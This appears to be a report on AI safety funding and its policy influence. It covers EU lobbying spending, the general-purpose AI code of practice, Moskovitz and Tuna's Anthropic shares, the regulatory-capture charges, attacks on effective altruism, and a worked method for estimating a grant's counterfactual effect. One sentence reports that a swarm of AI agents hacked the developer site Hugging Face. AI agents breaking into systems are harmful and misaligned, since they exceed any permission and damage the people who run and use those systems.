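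The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in *Finances* that Buterin is its largest donor "by far" and has no role in its decisions. His later criticism makes this more credible. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that in 2026 he distanced himself from FLI's political work and warned that big campaigns on AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a backlash. FLI also refuses money from AI companies.

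The EU Transparency Register, in which lobbyists declare their interests, gives some idea of the scale.

| Organization | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | €446,619 | EU advocacy, 2024 |
| The Future Society | €1,990,992 | Its entire budget, 2023 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | More than €35 million | EU lobbying, 2025 |

FLI's figure includes spending on salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*. The companies' total, from SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, averages at least €7 million per company, about 16 times what FLI spent. The companies also lobby on competition, privacy and other digital laws, so the gap on AI alone is probably smaller.

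The Future Society doesn't declare its lobbying costs, which noncommercial groups haven't had to do since September 2021. It lists the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). Its largest donors in 2023 were DALHAP Investments (€750,000), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (€377,000) and FLI (€365,000). Open Philanthropy isn't on the list, though community foundations often pass on money from donors they don't name. FLI supplied about 18 percent of The Future Society's budget, so the two groups were not fully independent of each other that year.

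Their digital-rights allies also depend on foundations. A report for the European AI & Society Fund (2023), which pools foundation money, called for at least three years of support so that civil society groups could follow the law's implementation.

### The critics

Industry groups said that rules on models contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, since most uses of a general-purpose system are harmless. They had a point about the original design, which was built on intended purposes. Boine and Rolnick, who wanted general-purpose systems regulated, said that adding them to such a law was like fitting a square peg into a round hole. The final text partly solves this problem by giving models their own chapter.

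Other critics distrusted FLI's motives. According to a summary by NEWS.am, Politico described it as a group backed by Elon Musk and linked to a controversial ideology. Some people feared that FLI would draw attention away from more pressing problems, though most found it pragmatic and effective in Brussels. FLI's articles of May 2022 support the view that it was pragmatic. They cite biased output, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide as reasons to regulate, and never mention human extinction. Since FLI was open elsewhere about its worry over extinction, the omission was more ordinary coalition-building than concealment.

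Members of such a coalition can agree on a law but disagree about why it matters. The digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, for example, demanded rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations because the models were already causing harm. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects that "superintelligence" gets too much attention when existing models urgently need governing. Corporate Europe Observatory mainly criticized the companies, and its *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes the AI Now Institute's conclusion that "There is no AI without Big Tech."

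### The code of practice

The law didn't spell out how to test a model or when a risk was too high. The Commission left that to a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the law. Drafting began in September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants and four working groups chaired by independent experts, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

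Critics complain that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and concludes that such pressure weakened the code. The Future Society published five recommendations for strengthening the third draft. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit research group, advised the Commission's AI Office on legal questions.

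The third draft also made tests for risks such as discrimination and disinformation voluntary, which revived the argument over which harms matter most. Current and former lawmakers, including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law, objected in a letter published by Fortune (2025). They feared that developers with extreme political views could distort European elections.

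They had limited success. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies have more discretion over whether to assess discrimination. A draft of the code moved specific harms from a mandatory list to an optional one, which is better evidence than anything in Biden's order that catastrophic risks displaced other concerns. It doesn't show that safety advocates caused the change, since companies also wanted a shorter list.

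The code partly revived FLI's earlier demand for outside checks. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions, for instance when they can't find a qualified one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

### Enforcement

Developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does this work. It planned to spend €9.08 million on contractors to help it monitor models and assess their risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. (FLI's newsletter and its website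 on the law are widely used guides, which gives a lobbyist an additional role as a source of neutral information.)

The AI Office's staff have become a subject of dispute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials in the office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He expects the movement's priorities to compete with a tradition centered on human rights. Britain's experience suggests that one reason for the links is that few people outside AI companies know how to test for catastrophic risks. But an office with limited staff has to choose which suspected violations to pursue first, so its officials' priorities could matter a great deal even if they apply the law faithfully.

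The rules on general-purpose models have also held up better than the earlier rules on high-risk uses. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk requirements until 2027 or 2028 and to exempt some industrial AI, but they kept the August date for general-purpose models, according to *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law*. They also confirmed the AI Office's authority over products that a developer builds on its own model, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). People unfairly rejected by a hiring program must still wait for protections that the Commission proposed in 2021, while the rules for the largest models, which the Commission had considered unnecessary, are in force.

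## Conflicts of interest and political attack

The couple who funded CSET's founding and Horizon's first fellows also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that AI laws would regulate. This mattered little while officials ignored advanced AI, but once governments began to act on the grantees' advice, critics asked who would benefit from it.

### The Anthropic shares

Dustin Moskovitz was one of the earliest investors in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, and served as a non-voting board observer. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times story reporting that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna transferred their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Fortune put the stake at $500 million and reported that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns. The couple's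 spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Times expected the couple's former stake to be worth billions. Outsiders can't be more precise without knowing the number of shares, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion by November 28.

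There were also personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Luke Muehlhauser had sat on Anthropic's board, and Jason Matheny had been one of its trustees. But Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

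After giving the shares away, the couple could no longer profit from them personally, but part of the conflict remained. A higher share price still means more money for the nonprofit, and presumably for causes the couple support.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was accusing the company of frightening lawmakers into passing rules that its competitors would struggle to meet. He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

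Sacks was accusing Anthropic, but the charge extends easily to its investors Moskovitz and Tuna. It would hold against them only if the rules their grantees promoted burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, and if the prospect of a higher share price had influenced the grants.

The proposals would have affected Anthropic in quite different ways. (Muehlhauser offered his as personal opinions, not as Open Philanthropy's policy.)

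| Proposal | Source | Possible gain for Anthropic | Possible cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip technology for China | CSET | Weaker Chinese rivals, more chips for American buyers | None obvious |
| Oversight of models that anyone can download | Alstott of RAND | A burden on rivals that publish their models | Little, since it keeps its own secret |
| Licenses for the most powerful models | Muehlhauser | Fewer new competitors | It would need licenses too |
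| Independent review, with unsafe models held back | Alstott of RAND | Small rivals might not afford it | Reviewers could block its products |
| Emergency shutdown of large computing clusters | Muehlhauser | None obvious | It could lose its computing power |

Chip controls fit the conflict-of-interest charge best, because Anthropic supported them and they hamper its Chinese competitors. But CSET's Saif Khan recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2019, before Anthropic existed, and he wanted chip sales to most civilian buyers in China to continue.

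The state laws that Sacks complained about fit less well. California's SB 53, which Berger and Oehlsen praised, applies to large developers, so it spares most startups. It could still help Anthropic against other large companies, because a company that already pays for safety work gains when the law makes its rivals pay for it too. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete."

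It is much harder to see why someone hoping for a higher share price would want the government to be able to block Anthropic's products or switch off its computers.

The donors were also concerned about AI years before they acquired the Anthropic shares. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and had given the field more than $580 million by November 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025). That was more than the reported value of the Anthropic stake, which makes profit an unlikely motive for the grants, although the stake has since become much more valuable.

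This order of events doesn't rule out that a financial interest influenced Open Philanthropy later. Its shift toward wanting democracies to keep their lead in AI suits an American AI company. China's progress could explain the shift just as well, but shareholders may not notice when their investment starts to affect their judgment.

In March 2026, after leaving the czar's job, Sacks complained that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips abroad. He allowed that its motive might be ideological, as the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. That is a different accusation from regulatory capture, though people who sincerely believe in a bad rule can do as much damage as people who profit from it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called it "convenient" for those who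 want faster AI development to treat talk of safety as a commercial tactic.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the donors have been too gentle with Anthropic. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests," according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Both her charge and Sacks's could be true, since a shareholder could welcome moderate rules that burden rivals and oppose a pause that stops everyone. Her charge is difficult to test because Berger has worried in public about advocates overstepping, which would be reason enough to turn down a protest group.

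### What the donors and Anthropic replied

Moskovitz answered both complaints on the day Anthropic went public. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told The Times, adding that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A slowdown would probably lower the share price, so his call for one is evidence against a financial motive, though he had already given up any personal profit by then.

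Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not" the "Anthropic Foundation" when asked about that impression. He pointed out that it funds many of the same subjects as the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues.

Jack Clark of Anthropic called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Gizmodo reported that he also said talking to startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard. A small company would generally find one national standard easier to follow than 50 state laws, so this at least partly answers the complaint about startups.

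### Which safeguards the funder used

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and can bring in an independent reviewer, take the investigator off the case, or have the investigator tell the people who approve the grant. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list, and they must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't refuse. The organization discourages them from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they become observers instead.

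Under these rules, an investigator who owned Anthropic shares might have to withdraw from a grant. The donors' own investments were the much larger conflict. Tuna chairs the organization's board, but the public summary of the rules doesn't mention her and her husband's investments or give a procedure for grants that could affect their value.

The 2025 transfer of Anthropic shares to a nonprofit was the main safeguard on the donors' side, and it went further than the law required. It was less strict than a sale, which Ian Hogarth had agreed to when he became chair of the British AI taskforce. If Moskovitz and Tuna had sold their shares and given away the proceeds, their charitable money would no longer have depended on Anthropic, but it would also have missed a huge gain. The couple could still name the nonprofit so that outsiders could check whether it funds AI policy work.

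Open Philanthropy did pay for criticism of its ideas through an essay contest on AI risk. It gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that, according to Berger and Oehlsen, strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking. However, people who criticize its views on risk do not necessarily criticize Anthropic.

A field with several large funders would be less exposed to the interests of any one of them. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Progress has been slow. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Coefficient Giving's advice, but most of that money went to global health.

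Grantees' own rules vary a lot. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety has no published policy on donations from AI company employees. Anthropic's safety policy requires that its outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky, who led the latest revision, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

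### Attacks from several sides

The press examined the funding before politicians did. Politico followed its 2023 story on Horizon's fellows with a report on AI safety lobbying in February 2024, and Senator Ted Cruz began his inquiries that summer. The conservative Washington Examiner then connected the funding to Anthropic more directly. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies backed organizations that warn the public about AI.

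The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, has promised to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Tarbell refuses money from companies that develop the most advanced AI and doesn't currently accept donations from their employees. But much of its money comes from people who consider AI dangerous, and readers of its grantees' articles should know that.

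The critics had commercial allies on chip policy. Nvidia had stood to lose billions from the restriction on its H20 chip, so it had a large financial interest in the freedom to sell chips abroad, which Sacks defended. The financial interests on each side, including Moskovitz's shares, don't make either Sacks's argument or the case for regulation wrong.

In September 2026 the political attack shifted from Anthropic to effective altruism itself. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had just warned publicly about AI, and President Trump had rejected an international slowdown. The Department of War wrote on social media, "Americanism, not effective altruism." Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that Emil Michael, an under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner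 2026) and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold 2026) both described effective altruists as a target of the administration that week.

People on the left also attacked effective altruism, but for other reasons. Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (The Nation) that the movement's excesses were far worse than the "doomerism" Trump complained about. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic), accused Silicon Valley's elite of embracing the movement to justify hoarding wealth.

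Some of Anthropic's former allies had also turned against the company. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the stock listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." Their opposition weakens the claim that AI safety advocates and Anthropic have the same interests.

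### Did the bipartisan plan fail?

Berger and Oehlsen had made bipartisan support one of their principles in 2025, but the September campaign shows they couldn't keep effective altruism itself out of partisan politics. The movement was clearly vulnerable because Moskovitz is one of the country's biggest Democratic donors and about 70 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left. Horizon had placed more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats, but that did little to protect the movement's reputation.

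The policies effective altruists supported fared better than the movement's name. Trump had already ordered voluntary reviews of new AI models in June. On September 29, two weeks after the attacks began, the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented both as proof that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). These measures fell short of the binding rules safety advocates wanted, but officials were still treating very advanced AI as something that needed a government response.

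The campaign also didn't calm the public. A Politico poll from around that time found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so the administration was attacking a belief that most Americans share in some form. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, but one poll can't establish a trend, and alarming news about AI or the warnings from Altman and Amodei could account for any increase.

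### Campaign money

Philanthropic grants are only part of the money spent to influence AI policy. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety regulation. That is nearly four times Open Philanthropy's combined grants to the Center for Responsible Innovation and Global Shield.

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action |
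| Open Philanthropy | $5.32 million over two years | Two advocacy groups |
| Anthropic employees | $401,250 | Four candidates, as of March 2026 |

The four candidates were Alex Bores, Valerie Foushee, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, all Democrats, which does little to support the case that AI safety is nonpartisan. An AI company's gift to a campaign group is better evidence for Sacks's charge than a foundation's grant to a think tank, because the company and its competitors must follow the resulting laws.

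None of this shows which side spent more in Washington. Berger and Oehlsen describe their opponents as "well-financed". Technology companies can pay for lobbying directly, while a private foundation cannot. In Brussels, the largest American technology companies far outspent the Future of Life Institute. Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2025 totaled far more than any of the advocacy sums in the table, but much of that money paid for technical research and training.

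### Grants that depend on share prices

Far more money may soon come from Anthropic's staff. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5 percent of its stock into a public benefit fund. Employees held stock and options worth nearly $250 billion at that price, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027.

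Berger told Smith that new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI policy, and personal pledges aren't legally binding. Anthropic's executives favor Coefficient Giving, which expects to give away $2 billion in 2026. Its pooled funds would make a rule like METR's harder to follow, because a grantee that refuses executives' money would have to find out who had paid into the fund.

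The new donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but more dependent on Anthropic. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." One provider of such scrutiny, Redwood Research, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The following July, OpenAI called it in to help analyze how a swarm of AI agents had hacked the developer site Hugging Face.

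At the offering price, the founders' pledge and the benefit fund were together worth about $187 billion. If Anthropic were valued at $1 trillion, they would be worth about $125 billion. The difference is 31 times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away this year.

Because this funding is tied to share prices, money for safety work will grow if AI advances quickly and investors profit, which is when people need it most. But a strict law or a long pause could push the shares down, so advocates who won either could lose part of their funding.

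## Judging whether the money changed policy

Coefficient Giving now makes larger AI grants after shorter investigations. In a September 2026 update, it reported that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and that most of the grants over $20 million it had ever made to reduce catastrophic risks were from that year. It is too early to know what those grants will achieve. The older policy grants are better evidence of whether this kind of spending works, but their effects are hard to establish even years later.

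Judging whether a grant changed policy requires estimating its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Even if the government follows a think tank's good advice, the grant that funded the think tank may have changed nothing. Another donor might have paid for the think tank, another group might have given the same advice, or officials might already have made up their minds.

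### Four questions about a grant

An evaluator can break the problem into four questions:

1. Would the organization have existed without the grant?
2. Would someone else have done the same work in time?
3. Would officials have made the same decision anyway?
4. Was the decision good?

Other donors' behavior helps show whether an organization could have found the money elsewhere. The Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $2 million in November 2019, so at least one other foundation was interested in part of the center's work. But that grant came after the center already existed, and it was less than 4 percent of the $55 million that Open Philanthropy had provided ten months earlier. Without the founding grant, Matheny might have started something much smaller or taken the idea to an existing think tank.

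To judge whether others would have done the work, an evaluator has to know who was already studying the subject. CSIS published a paper on China's chip industry the month CSET began, but CSIS might not have compared different cutoffs for equipment controls by 2021, as Saif Khan did. The evaluator also has to know what officials wanted before they got the advice, to judge whether they would have acted anyway. Whether the decision was good depends on its effects, which the evaluator can't learn by studying the grantee.

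Funders also react to one another. In the comments under Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, a user posted an anonymous grantee's account of receiving $200,000 from another funder while Open Philanthropy was still considering its application. Open Philanthropy then agreed to cover the lower of two proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. If this account is right, the other funder's money probably freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy to spend on something else instead of enlarging the project.

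### A worked example

Suppose a think tank gave advice on one policy, and the government followed it. The chances below are hypothetical and are not estimates for CSET:

- 0.8 that the think tank would not have existed without the grant
- 0.5 that, without the think tank, nobody else would have done the work in time
- 0.2 that, without the work, officials would have decided differently

The chance that the grant changed the decision is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percent. This may be lower than an evaluator who finds each condition fairly plausible would expect.

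Open Philanthropy gave CSET about $102 million. If these chances applied, a policy would have to be worth $102 million ÷ 0.08 = $1.275 billion to society for the grants to break even on that policy alone. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance that the grants changed the decision | Policy value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8% | $1.275 billion |
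| The think tank certainly needed the grant (1.0) | 10% | $1.02 billion |
| It could probably have found other money (0.4) | 4% | $2.55 billion |
| Nobody else would have done the work (1.0) | 16% | $638 million |
| Others would very probably have done it (0.1) | 1.6% | $6.375 billion |
| Officials could have gone either way (0.5) | 20% | $510 million |
| Officials had almost decided already (0.02) | 0.8% | $12.75 billion |

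Proving that the think tank needed the grant would raise the answer only from 8 to 10 percent, because the chance that it did was already high. The evaluator's view of what officials would have done matters much more, since the last two rows differ by a factor of 25. But funders usually know a lot about how much a grantee needed their money and much less about what happened inside a government department.

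If the policy is harmful, the expected value of the grants is negative. An 8 percent chance of having caused a policy worth $5 billion is worth $400 million, or $298 million after subtracting the cost of the grants. If the policy instead does $5 billion of harm, the expected loss is $400 million plus the cost of the grants, or $502 million, and a more influential think tank would have done even more damage. Muehlhauser was troubled by uncertainty about whether a policy would do good or harm. A funder who thought $5 billion of good and $5 billion of harm were the only possibilities would have to be about 63 percent sure the policy was good to break even.

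CSET's funding also paid for hundreds of reports and briefings, so one policy shouldn't have to justify all of it. Suppose the center had worked on five policies, with the same chances for each. If it needed the grant, it had a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of changing any one policy. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of changing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance that it needed the grant gives about a 33 percent chance that the grant changed at least one policy.

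An essay on advocacy in the Stanford Social Innovation Review also recommends judging a funder's whole portfolio, over as long a period as possible. It compares two huge American campaigns, for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate legislation never reached the Senate floor, and the difference may have been mainly luck. Funders would have learned very little about the advocates' skill from judging either campaign alone. But a portfolio evaluation has to include the policies that did harm, or it will make almost any funder look good.

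The arithmetic also counts a grant as either changing a decision or not, but advice more often changes only part of a decision. If CSET persuaded officials to set the cutoff for logic chips at 16 nm instead of 28 nm, it deserves credit or blame only for the difference between those cutoffs. If a report brought a rule forward by six months, the grant's effect was six extra months of the rule.

### Four tests for the evidence

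The example doesn't show how an evaluator would arrive at a number like 0.2. Political scientists approach this kind of problem with process tracing, which means looking closely at the evidence within a single case to see which explanation it fits. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests, which differ in whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

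| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | What passing does to rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | Weakens them slightly |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | Weakens them somewhat |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Less plausible, but still possible | Weakens them a lot |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed | Ruled out | Rules them out |

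Collier illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer dies from a blow to the head. The dog at the stable did nothing that night, which is a straw in the wind because it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the dog knew whoever took the horse, perhaps the trainer himself. Someone had also drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry. Only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for curry that evening, so the curry is a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began there.

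The curry also rules out a stranger who was lurking around the stable, because the claim that he was the killer fails a hoop test. Suicide fails one too, because the trainer couldn't have shattered his own skull. That leaves the horse, which kicked the trainer when he tried to injure it.

No single clue in the story is doubly decisive, and BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, warns that such evidence is rare in practice. Holmes solves the case by combining clues and eliminating suspects, and evaluators usually have to do the same.

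Ruling out an explanation is harder with policies, because several can be true at once. Collier acknowledged in a 2019 addendum that his article had treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, when they can also be compatible. CSET's research and officials' worries about China could both have contributed to the chip rules, so strong evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.

Timing is often the easiest hoop test for a think tank. Rich (2009), in *Policy Influence*, tells how Paul Weyrich, then working for a Republican senator, received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport program from the American Enterprise Institute in 1971. It arrived days after the Senate had voted, so it couldn't have changed the vote. The episode became part of the story of why Weyrich helped start the Heritage Foundation. Timing also rules out CSET's paper on AI accidents as an explanation for the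 commission's advice on testing, because the paper came out four months after the final report.

### The tests applied to five cases

Matheny's acknowledgment that RAND assisted the White House is nearly conclusive evidence that RAND helped write the 2023 executive order. It is only weak evidence that the order would have been different without RAND, and it is no evidence that Open Philanthropy's money paid for the work.

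| Case | Claim | Evidence and test | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission, 2019–2021 | Matheny and CSET improved its advice on export controls | Matheny was a commissioner (hoop, passed); the advice overlapped with CSET's research (straw in the wind) | Plausible | Internal drafts that show who proposed what |
| Chip rules, 2022 | CSET helped shape the equipment controls | CSET published detailed advice first (hoop, passed); the rules resembled it, and Khan worked at the NSC (straws in the wind) | Probable | Drafts, and officials' accounts of how they chose the cutoffs |
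| Executive order, 2023 | RAND helped write section 4 | Matheny's acknowledgment (close to a smoking gun) | Confirmed | RAND's drafts, and records of who paid for them |
| UK institute, from 2023 | Open Philanthropy's grantees supplied expertise | The taskforce named them as partners (smoking gun) | Confirmed | What each partner did, and who could have replaced it |
| EU rules, 2021–2024 | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) helped get general-purpose AI into the law | FLI proposed this before the final text (hoop, passed); parts of its text match (straw in the wind) | Plausible, as one cause among several | Negotiators' reasons for accepting the rules |

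The two confirmed claims are about who took part. They don't show whether a government would have acted differently without the grantees, which a funder would need to know.

The evidence gives less support to bolder claims. Jacobin's suggestion that CSET directed the chip rules comes close to failing a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible, because the rules went against CSET's advice on civilian sales. The claim that Open Philanthropy's money secured the EU rules is weaker still, because Open Philanthropy's last recorded grant to FLI came before the Commission had proposed the law.

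Much of the missing evidence is in government files or the memories of a few dozen officials. An evaluator could ask those officials which sources they used, and mention grantees only afterward to avoid suggesting the answer. It would help if neither the funder nor its critics paid the evaluator, and if officials could speak anonymously.

### What published evaluations found

No published evaluation of these grants has gone that far. Founders Pledge's evaluation of Horizon drew on interviews with several current and former fellows and several other people who work in US policy. All the fellows said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. This is relevant because it concerns what the fellows might otherwise have done. But people often credit a program that has just helped them, and Founders Pledge doesn't report speaking to anyone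 Horizon rejected. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a good comparison, since many of them probably wanted government jobs just as much.

Founders Pledge also writes that more money for Horizon would have more impact "without necessarily displacing other funders." It gives no evidence for this, though displacement directly affects whether a new donation matters. It names no sponsor for the evaluation and ends it by encouraging people to donate.

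The funder's own staff wrote most of the other reviews. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said its grantees had contributed to events including the UK's AI Safety Summit, President Biden's executive order and a meeting of American and Chinese scientists. It added that its funding sometimes played only a modest role in the year's major developments. It didn't explain how it had established any contribution or which ones were modest, so readers can't tell whether a grantee drafted part of the order or just sent a few comments.

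Open Philanthropy has a more rigorous method internally. Berger wrote in 2025 that its grantmakers practice predicting the main outcomes of grants they approve and track the results. A record of these forecasts would be very useful, because nobody can quietly revise a written prediction to fit what happened later, but Berger published no scores for the AI policy grants. Its value would also depend on what the staff predicted, since a think tank can publish every report it promised without changing any decisions. At least one advocacy group has complained that the big AI safety funders never told it what they would count as success.

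When Berger listed the organization's biggest wins in March 2026, he named specific reforms in housing, including a zoning overhaul in New York and California's SB 79. For AI, he said only that the organization had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". He claimed no credit for the chip rules, the executive order or the EU's law. He may have thought claiming credit would be politically unwise, or the organization may not have believed it could prove an effect.

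Coefficient Giving was less cautious that July, when it praised the Institute for Progress for "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" without describing a method or giving examples. The praise appeared in an announcement that it had hired the institute's co-founder, Caleb Watney. Coefficient Giving had also been an early funder of the institute, so it had two reasons to judge the institute's work favorably.

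Effective altruists outside the organization have also tried to judge whether the money changed policy. Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, read CSET's testimony to Congress and some of its research. He found the testimony thoughtful, including its recommendation, made before the 2022 rules, to control exports of chipmaking equipment. But he couldn't tell whether any of it had affected policy, or whether anyone was using the predictions from Foretell, CSET's forecasting project. He was also unsure whether the center's work would ease or worsen an arms race.

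Sempere based his favorable conclusion about CSET partly on Open Philanthropy's willingness to keep funding it. He said that without the renewed funding, he would still have guessed that CSET was valuable, but would have been fairly unsure that it was a comparatively good bet. This was a reasonable judgment for someone with little inside information, but it means Open Philanthropy couldn't treat his conclusion as independent confirmation of its own.

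Sempere warned that the post might contain errors, and noted that his earlier review of 24 grants had contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones. He does not name a sponsor in his section on CSET.

### What scholars know about think tanks

Research on think tanks in general might supply a starting estimate of how often they change policy. In *Think Tanks*, Leeson, Ryan and Williamson followed free-market think tanks across the US states over time and looked for effects on eight economic policies these groups wanted to change. They found little evidence that the think tanks were associated with more market-friendly policies, but stronger evidence of an association with citizens' views on markets and government. They suggested that any connection to policy might be long-term and indirect. If so, an evaluator who looks for a think tank's influence in a single regulation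 may miss it.

According to the abstract of another version of the paper, also called *Think Tanks*, the think tanks did have a market-friendly effect on several of the policies, though a much smaller one than lobby groups had. The two abstracts describe the same kind of data and the same eight objectives, so the difference in results apparently comes from choices in the analysis. New York University's Development Research Institute issued one version, and the Mercatus Center, which itself promotes market-oriented ideas, issued the other. Neither abstract lists the research's funders.

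These studies are also a poor match for CSET, so it is risky to apply their average result to chip policy. Free-market groups in the states argue about broad economic questions on which most politicians already have opinions. Very few officials had a view on which lithography machines to restrict, so a specialist could have had more influence there.

Donald Abelson, a political scientist at the University of Western Ontario, studied influence with less emphasis on statistics. According to Western News, the university's publication, he concluded that think tanks have less influence on policy than their media visibility suggests. Think tank directors tend to disagree, at least in public. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, Abelson quotes the head of a Canadian think tank who told him in an interview that measuring its policy impact was "virtually impossible". Neither source names a sponsor for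 his research.

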